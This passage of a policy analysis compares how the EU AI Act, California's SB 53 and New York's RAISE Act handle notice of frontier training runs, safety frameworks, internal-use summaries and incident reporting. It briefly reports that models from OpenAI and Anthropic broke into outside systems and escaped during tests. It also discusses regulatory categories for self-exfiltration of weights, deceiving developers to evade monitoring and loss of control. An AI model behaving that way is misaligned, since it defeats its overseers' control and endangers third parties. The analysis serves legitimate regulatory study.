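The Commission can also designate a model that has not crossed the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. For a designated model, the duties start only when the Commission informs the developer. After six months the developer may ask for a reassessment, but must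 give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

This is the EU's answer to the objection that measuring compute misses small but capable models, but it works only if officials find out about those models. In August 2026 the AI Office opened a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, and a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU.

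Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear how many models developers have notified the Commission about, and press coverage of the first enforcement steps gives no figure. Rijo counted 33 public models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, which gives a rough sense of scale. That count is a poor guide to the number of notifications because those models have until August 2027 to comply and newer ones have since come out.

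### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The most contested question about the EU regime is whether this exclusion cancels the duty to report a training run.

*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on the Chinese news site Huxiu, argues that the notification requirement leaves a large gap. The Act imposes its duties on a "provider", which it defines as someone who places a model on the market, and "placing on the market" means supplying the model in the EU for the first time. Together with the research exclusion, these definitions suggest that a model still in internal testing has no provider, so nobody owes any duties for it.

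However, the law would make little sense if that were read strictly. Article 52 requires notice once a developer knows that a model *will* pass the threshold, and according to the preamble, developers should know this before training ends. The preamble also calls for risk management across the model's "entire" lifecycle, which the Commission says begins when pre-training starts.

The guidelines suggest a way to reconcile the two by referring to developers that are training or planning a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. On this reading, a company that plans a commercial model must report the run at the start, while one doing pure research need not unless its plans change. A developer that keeps a model out of the EU altogether also has nothing to report.

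Much therefore depends on the company's intentions, which outsiders cannot easily check. A laboratory might also keep its strongest model for its own staff. The European Commission partly addresses this problem by treating internal use as placing on the market when a company uses a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer whose engineers rely on an unreleased model to write the software behind its public chatbot might well qualify. One that uses the model only to run experiments probably would not. No court has yet ruled on this question.

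### The reports that follow

Two sets of commitments apply to a model in the stricter class, and people often confuse them. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act bind every developer but contain hardly any dates. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary and much more specific.

Under Article 55, developers must evaluate their models, which includes having testers attack them, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the model and the machines it runs on, and report serious incidents. The Code explains how a company can meet these requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

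| Document | Required of every developer by the Act | Promised by signatories of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Keep it up to date; supply it when the AI Office asks | Use a standard form |
| Safety and Security Framework | No such document, but a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | Complete it within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release; send it to the AI Office within five business days |
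| Model Report | No such document | Send it by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
| Serious-incident report | "Without undue delay" | First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

The technical documentation, which developers keep on file, describes the model's architecture, its training process and data, and the computation and energy it used. The AI Office must request this documentation to see it. According to the Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), each request will state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is "strictly necessary". Officials must keep what they receive confidential.

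Signatories of the *Safety and Security Chapter* promise to create, implement and update a company-wide framework for managing systemic risk, and to notify the AI Office of it. The framework defines levels of risk, lists the safeguards the company will need at each level, and includes an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next level. It must also identify who in the company is responsible and the points during development when staff will run extra tests. Signatories review it at least once a year.

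In the Model Report, which covers a single model, the company describes how it trained the model, what the model can do and how people are likely to use it. The company must also explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. The report includes any available assessments by outside evaluators and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Those examples provide a small amount of the kind of raw test data that the Future of Life Institute wanted from BIS.

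Together, the framework and the Model Report cover most of what is missing from the notification, including data, methods, tests and security, but they arrive much later. The framework may reach the AI Office about five weeks after the notification, when a fast run could already be over. The full Model Report is due only when the company releases the model. Early in a run, officials therefore know how much computation it will use and, from the framework, how the company plans to manage risk in general, but they may learn nothing about the risks of that particular model until the public can use it.

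Incident reports follow their own timetable. A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, among them cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights to somewhere outside the developer's control. Signatories measure the deadline from the day they learn that their model was involved:

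| Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

In the first report, the company describes what happened, whom it harmed, how the model contributed and what the company has done about it. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has published a template for these reports. As the law firm act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, much as a company can report a data breach under EU privacy law without automatically being punished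 for it.

A company that has not signed the Code must still meet the duties in the Act and explain to the AI Office how it does so, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they keep their commitments under the Code, and it may take the Code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory that sends its Model Report a week late has broken a commitment, but it has broken the law only if it also failed to assess and manage the risks.

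### What the AI Office can do with the information

The Commission's powers form a ladder, although it does not always have to climb every rung:

- Article 91: it can demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance.
- Article 92: it can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts, and can demand access through an interface or to the source code. It may do this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.
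- Article 93: it can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and can have it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

At each stage, the AI Office may first hold talks with the company. If the company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The process is backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

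If the Commission received the bioweapons report imagined in the previous section, it could therefore go further than BIS by ordering its own evaluation and, if that confirmed a serious risk, taking the model off the EU market. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that evaluations can take place before release, but that power depends on the same disputed question of how far the Act covers unreleased models.

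The regime still does not amount to licensing. A developer needs no approval, and the Commission has to find grounds for intervening.

The EU also has to recruit staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In an open letter, civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rely on what developers say about themselves. They demanded that the EU learn to verify such statements, including figures for the use of computation, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The criticism applies directly to the notification, because a developer supplies the estimate, chooses the method and documents its own assumptions, and the procedure does not require a cloud company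 or anyone else to confirm the result.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Reports differ on when it sent the first requests, with dates between 24 August and 1 September 2026, and on whether the recipients were a few leading developers or more than 30 companies. Most of these differences are only apparent.

Mätzler, whose firm deals with the AI Office on behalf of developers, dates the requests to Monday 24 August. That fits an interview published two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Huxiu gives 29 August as the day Virkkunen confirmed the requests, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE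 réclame des informations* (2026) reported them on 1 September. The later dates therefore seem to be those of announcements and press reports.

The numbers differ because the Commission asked about two subjects. According to Euractiv, it sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. It sent questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send these to every developer because it had been in close contact with some for months.

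The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. These correspond to the general duties in Article 55. The Commission labelled the letter a "simple request for information", the mildest form available. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a formal demand, then fine the company if it still does not answer.

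Virkkunen did not name any recipients in August. In October she told a group of news agencies that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported. By then the Commission had turned its attention to the summer's accidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI had notified the AI Office of its incident. The Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, whether they affected anyone in the EU, and what the companies had since changed. According to Uuk, it also wanted to know about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

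This was not formally an investigation, though some headlines already called it one. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It also cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

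If they do, the research exclusion will be central to the case, because both companies' models escaped during testing. Lawyers have disputed that the Act covers such incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A decision on that argument would also help settle whether a developer has to report a large run if it does not intend to sell the resulting model.

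### The review of the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or add other measures such as benchmarks, without repeating the full legislative process. It would have to adopt a "delegated act", secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block within three months. The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art.

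In 2026 the European Commission described the threshold as "currently under review", but no new figure appears in coverage of enforcement since August.

If the Commission adopted the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended, the trillion-parameter model from the first section would no longer trigger a notification. More importantly, its developer would not have to do risk assessments or report incidents unless the Commission designated the model. The 36 evaluators would have fewer models to watch, but they would rely more on their own ability to spot dangerous models below the threshold.

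## California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not require developers to tell the state when they plan, start or finish a training run, or when a run passes a threshold. Starting a run above 10^26 FLOP makes a company a "frontier developer", which brings other duties. Most of them concern what the company publishes, how it uses the finished model and what it reports after an accident.

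Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes.

### What changes when a run begins

A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a general-purpose model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Because intended use counts, a company can qualify on the first day of training. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither definition requires the company to be based in California.

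Starting a new run does not change an established laboratory's obligations, because its earlier runs already made it a frontier developer. A newcomer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework, and an official who notices it might guess that a run is under way. A newcomer with less revenue does not have to send anything to the state until it has a reportable accident, or publish anything until it releases the model. This group could include a start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has few sales.

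The wording also leaves some doubt about models still in training. A "frontier model" is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. In the earlier example, a developer with 100,000 H100 chips starts training on 1 May and passes that figure on about 30 May. Read literally, the law makes the company a frontier developer during those four weeks, but the new model is not yet a frontier model, so an accident involving it would not be reportable. A court might disagree, because the law also refers to a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model.

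Unlike the European Commission, California would receive no notice of this run at all.

The documents the law requires later do not have to state the training compute either. If a company files nothing, Cal OES cannot tell from its own records whether the company is below the threshold or ignoring the law. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must favour definitions that outsiders can verify and that companies can apply before they start training.

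### Which computation counts

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". The BIS draft left open whether to count this later training. A main run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP followed by 2 × 10^25 FLOP of further training totals 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes the result a frontier model. A developer that stops just below the threshold can therefore cross it months later without another large run. After a main run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11% more computation is enough.

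SB 53 is less clear about companies that modify another developer's model. The modified model seems to count as a frontier model if the original training run was large enough. But the company modifying it is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. For example, a company might use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that another developer trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It apparently would not take on the original developer's duties in California, but it would in the EU, because the modification used more than a third of the original compute.

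SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by changing the number format. Unlike the European Commission, it does not list which computation to include, and it does not mention synthetic training data, discarded samples or the "parent" model used in distillation. A developer whose main run used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to decide for itself whether the computation spent generating its training data takes the total over the threshold.

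### The duties that do exist

Two of the law's reporting duties result in public documents, and the others in confidential reports:

| Duty | Who owes it | Recipient | Timing | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | How the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of risk assessments |
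| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, and whether it involved internal use |
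| Urgent disclosure | All frontier developers | Police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Not specified |

Nearly all of these duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk may come from developing, storing, using or releasing the model. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

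- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from other sources, and from lawful federal government activity. It also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

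SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" is narrower than the EU's definition of "systemic risk", which extends to fundamental rights and public health generally. A model that might help a criminal kill ten people does not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however likely the crime is.

### The framework and the transparency report

A large developer's framework must explain how the company handles ten subjects. They include the levels of ability it considers dangerous, the safeguards it applies at each level, its use of outside evaluators, and its security for unreleased model weights. The framework must also explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses one "extensively internally". An official would want to know about several of these subjects, such as tests and security, for a planned run. But the framework covers all of a company's frontier models at once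 and need not mention any particular run.

The company must follow its own framework, but the law sets no minimum for what the framework promises. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers shortly before the final votes, notes that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the lighter approach, saying it leaves room to experiment and bases rules on demonstrated risks.

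ARI's criticism matters for notification as well as for safety standards. A company has to carry out early tests during training if it has promised them in writing, but not if it has promised tests only before release. Two companies could therefore conduct identical runs and be required to take quite different precautions.

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plans for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said its framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sets out capability levels for evaluating its models against these risks.

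Developers publish the transparency report later, when they make a model available to others. Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and provide a website and a means of contact. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the role of outside evaluators in those assessments, and the other steps they took under the framework. A company can include all this in the "system card" that laboratories commonly publish with a new model.

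Giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count as releasing it, so a company can have outsiders examine a model for months before it must publish a transparency report. The company may also redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law does not give Cal OES a right to see that text.

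### The internal-use summary

SB 53's closest equivalent to notice before release is the summary of risks from internal use. A laboratory's staff often work with a new model for weeks or months before the public can, perhaps to write code, run experiments or help train the next model. If a large developer assesses whether this use could cause a catastrophe, it must send Cal OES a summary of the assessment, even if it never releases the model. The EU's notification requirement, by contrast, may not cover a model that a company develops purely for research.

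Suppose the developer that began training on 1 May finishes 90 days later, on about 30 July, and its engineers start using the model in August. If the company sends its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, Cal OES could first read about the model at the end of September, almost five months after training began. If the company released the model in mid-September, the public would have it before Cal OES received the summary. If staff had tried an early version in June, however, the summary at the end of that month could have mentioned it.

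The developer also partly controls the date. Three months is only the default, and the developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing, without the agency's consent. The law does not define what is reasonable or what counts as internal use.

The law does not specify the contents of the summary either, so a company might leave out:

- the name of the model and the computation used to train it;
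- when training began and ended;
- how many employees or automated systems use the model, and for what;
- the test results behind the company's conclusion;
- disagreements among its staff or outside evaluators;
- any risk too small to meet the definition of a catastrophe.

A company could apparently send a single page saying that it had assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models and found it to be low. Officials reading it might not realise that the company had a new model.

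Two other provisions make an empty summary harder to justify. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Since the company must comply with its framework, it cannot skip an assessment it has promised. The company also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. These provisions help make the summary honest, but they do not require it to be detailed.

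Lawmakers originally planned to make this information public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments replaced public assessments of internal models with confidential summaries. Confidentiality gives developers one less reason to omit sensitive details, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking the quality of the summaries.

### Which accidents a developer must report

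The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. For two of them, it requires a death or bodily injury:

| Kind of incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of model weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality | Some harm, which can be damage to property |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
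| Use of deception by a model against its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The requirement of actual injury excludes some events that officials would probably want to hear about. If foreign spies copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to tell Cal OES unless somebody later used the stolen model to injure people. By then the state would have lost the chance to prepare. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would normally have to report such a theft to the AI Office within five days.

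Suppose a company loses control of a model, which then disables a payment network and causes $300 million in losses. The company would probably have nothing to report unless the model had also deceived it, because nobody was injured and the damage was well below $1 billion. If the model had instead disabled a hospital's equipment and injured one patient, the company would have 15 days to file a report.

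The second category in the table, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", is ambiguous. It most naturally means that the catastrophe has happened, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A broader reading would include smaller harm from an event that could have been catastrophic.

Deception is the only category that clearly requires no harm. It excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so a company testing whether its model will lie does not have to report a lie. The exception does not obviously cover a model that deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as hacking. But a company could argue that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and Cal OES decided that OpenAI's July 2026 breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

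The 24-hour rule has a similar weakness. It covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights or a loss of control does not count as a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt. On a strict reading, a developer that loses control of a model and expects it to kill someone tomorrow has no duty under this clause to warn anyone today, unless the incident also falls into another category. Lawmakers almost certainly did not intend this, and a court might reject that reading.

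According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments to the bill limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The committee describes this change as a concession to opponents. Other concessions included dropping independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

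The law's whistleblower provisions are broader. They count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it damages property, even if nobody is injured, and they also cover a frontier developer's smaller models. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. These employees may tell the state Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, including a risk that arises during development. Such an employee could therefore legally warn the state about a dangerous training run in progress, even though the company need not report it. The final law does not extend these protections to contractors.

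### What Cal OES can do with the reports

Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs developers to a secure online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The public can report incidents through the same portal. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public.

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them by request. Cal OES must also restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

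Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The clause on sharing does not mention internal-use summaries, so if a summary described a model that could help build a biological weapon, the clause would not expressly permit Cal OES to send it to federal biosecurity experts.

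From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report annually to the legislature and the governor, with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report does not have to cover internal-use summaries. Even the incident figures could be difficult to anonymise because there are so few frontier developers. Lawmakers would learn little from a count alone, but a detailed account of one accident might identify the company.

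SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to approve a training run, stop one or keep a model off the market. It also does not let the agency demand the full risk assessment behind a summary, inspect a laboratory or test a model. A developer may amend an incident report when it learns more but doesn't have to, whereas signatories of the EU's Code promise regular updates. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach of the reporting duties, and the court can impose fines.

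If the company in the earlier bioweapons example disclosed its finding to Cal OES in an internal-use summary, Cal OES could ask for more detail, but the company would be free to refuse.

California might also stop receiving some incident reports. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, even if they don't require any reports to California. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

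### The first year

Little is publicly known about what developers have filed since January 2026. The Cal OES page does not give the number of incident reports or summaries. On 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. She also said that when the law passed, no frontier company had reached the level of danger that would require an incident report. An absence of reported incidents would therefore not prove either that companies were ignoring the law or that nothing had gone wrong.

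Outsiders can compare the public documents with what a developer promised, but they can't do this for internal-use summaries. In September, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a long guide to implementing the law. Singer and colleagues treat several basic choices as still open, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. They conclude that California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and build its capacity to evaluate models. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the guide, has since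 moved to Cal OES, so the agency has at least some of the expertise it needs to interpret the reports.

OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 before Newsom signed it, asked in August for a stronger version. It wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). These would include conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, even if nobody was injured. The proposal would extend the law to cover accidents during training, but it would still not require developers to give notice that a run had started.

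The request came in the last days of the legislative session. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported on 18 September that Newsom had then ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. The deadline for signing bills passed on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). By then, Newsom had signed two related bills, SB 813 on independent organisations that assess AI models and AB 1405 on a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November, his office announced the results of the review in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), and wider incident reporting was still only a recommendation.

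The recommendations go much further than OpenAI's request. The state would set minimum standards and require companies to undergo independent testing during training and before and after release. In an emergency, officials could order a model shut down immediately. They could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. The announcement does not propose a separate notice at the start of a run, but a company would have to tell its independent testers about the run so they could examine the model during training.

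## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. Lawmakers copied most of the final text from the California law, including the definitions of a frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. But they required large developers to register with the state, gave companies 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident, and let the regulator consider further reporting duties. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which mainly supervises banks and insurers. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law that adds independent audits.

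### From the June 2025 bill to the March 2026 amendment

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared it that summer with SB 53 and a Michigan bill, and found that state lawmakers had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. The New York bill still required more than publishing documents. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, it prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

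According to Cooley, the bill defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million across all its frontier models. A frontier model normally had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that a distilled model also counted if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation.

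Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24. The bill would therefore have missed some ordinary models just above the compute threshold but covered distilled models far below it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry. It also reported that the law covered companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but that threshold was in the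 agreed amendment, not the text Hochul had signed. Reports from that winter often describe the amendment as if it were already law.

Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original, stricter text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after becoming law, so it may technically have been in force for eight days.

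| | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers above the spending thresholds | All frontier developers; more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered if distillation cost at least $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| Main safety document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Report at release | None | Transparency report |
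| Report on internal use | None | Summary every three months |
| Incidents | Includes theft of weights and failed controls, without injury | California's four kinds |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | DFS office |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement |
| Annual audit | Yes | No |
| Ban on dangerous releases | Yes | No |

The revenue test helps companies that spend heavily before they have many customers. A start-up with $1 billion in computing costs and $50 million in revenue would have been a large developer under the original text. Now it must publish a basic transparency report for each frontier model it releases and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to register, publish a framework or send summaries about internal use to DFS.

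The amendment also removed most of the reportable incidents, though it kept the 72-hour deadline. The original list, as summarised by the National Law Review, included theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. If spies had copied a company's weights, the company might have had to report the theft to the state within 72 hours. Under the final text, it must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury, as in California.

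The amended law gives the regulator slightly more control over internal-use reporting than SB 53 does. A large developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform Cal OES. DFS may also share the summaries with other government bodies, which SB 53 does not expressly allow.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. He argues that some of the most serious risks may appear before release, because laboratories often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. How much sharing would help other states depends on how informative the reports are, and New York's requirements for their contents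 are no more detailed than California's.

The amendment deleted the original text's ban on retaliation against staff and contractors who reported safety concerns to the company or the Attorney General. Lawmakers did not replace it with California's version, so anyone who wants to warn the state about a training run must rely on general employment law for protection.

### The disclosure statement

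The main addition with no counterpart in California is a register of large frontier developers. Under section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, such a company may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
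- the addresses of its headquarters and each of its New York offices;
- its owners;
- three contacts, the first of whom must handle questions from DFS and other government bodies.

The ownership disclosure rules are much stricter for private companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, which will often mean a parent company or nobody.

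A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information materially changes. DFS publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. Registered companies pay for the office, including its indirect costs, in "pro rata shares". The law does not specify whether DFS divides these costs equally or by some other measure, such as revenue.

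The developer does not have to wait for approval, although the act's wording resembles a licensing requirement. The act gives DFS no express power to reject a complete statement or to stop a company that has not filed one. After a hearing, DFS can charge an unregistered developer $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

DFS can learn from the register which companies to supervise, but very little about what they are training. Suppose the developer with 100,000 H100 chips registers on 1 January 2027 and its corporate details stay the same. Its next statement is due in January 2029. At 40% utilisation, it could complete about 25 successive runs of 10^26 FLOP in those two years without changing anything in its filing. An official would want to know eight things about a planned run, and the statement covers only part of the first, by identifying the company responsible.

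Registration might reveal a company's first frontier training run. A company with more than $500 million in revenue but no earlier frontier model would have to file before developing one in New York, so seeing it on the public list would suggest that training was about to begin.

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If engineers in California train a model in a Texas data centre, the act might not apply until New Yorkers can use the model. It would probably apply earlier if a research team in New York also worked on the model.

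### What starts the 72-hour and 24-hour clocks

The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company that discovers an incident a month after it happens therefore still has three days to report it. But managers cannot delay the deadline by refusing to believe strong evidence, because the test is whether the facts they have would support a reasonable belief.

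Suppose a developer loses control of a model, which disables hospital equipment and injures a patient. At noon on Thursday, the hospital sends the company logs that clearly implicate the model. The company's safety committee reaches a formal conclusion at noon the following Monday. The report is due on Sunday if the deadline is counted from the logs, or the following Thursday if it is counted from the committee's decision.

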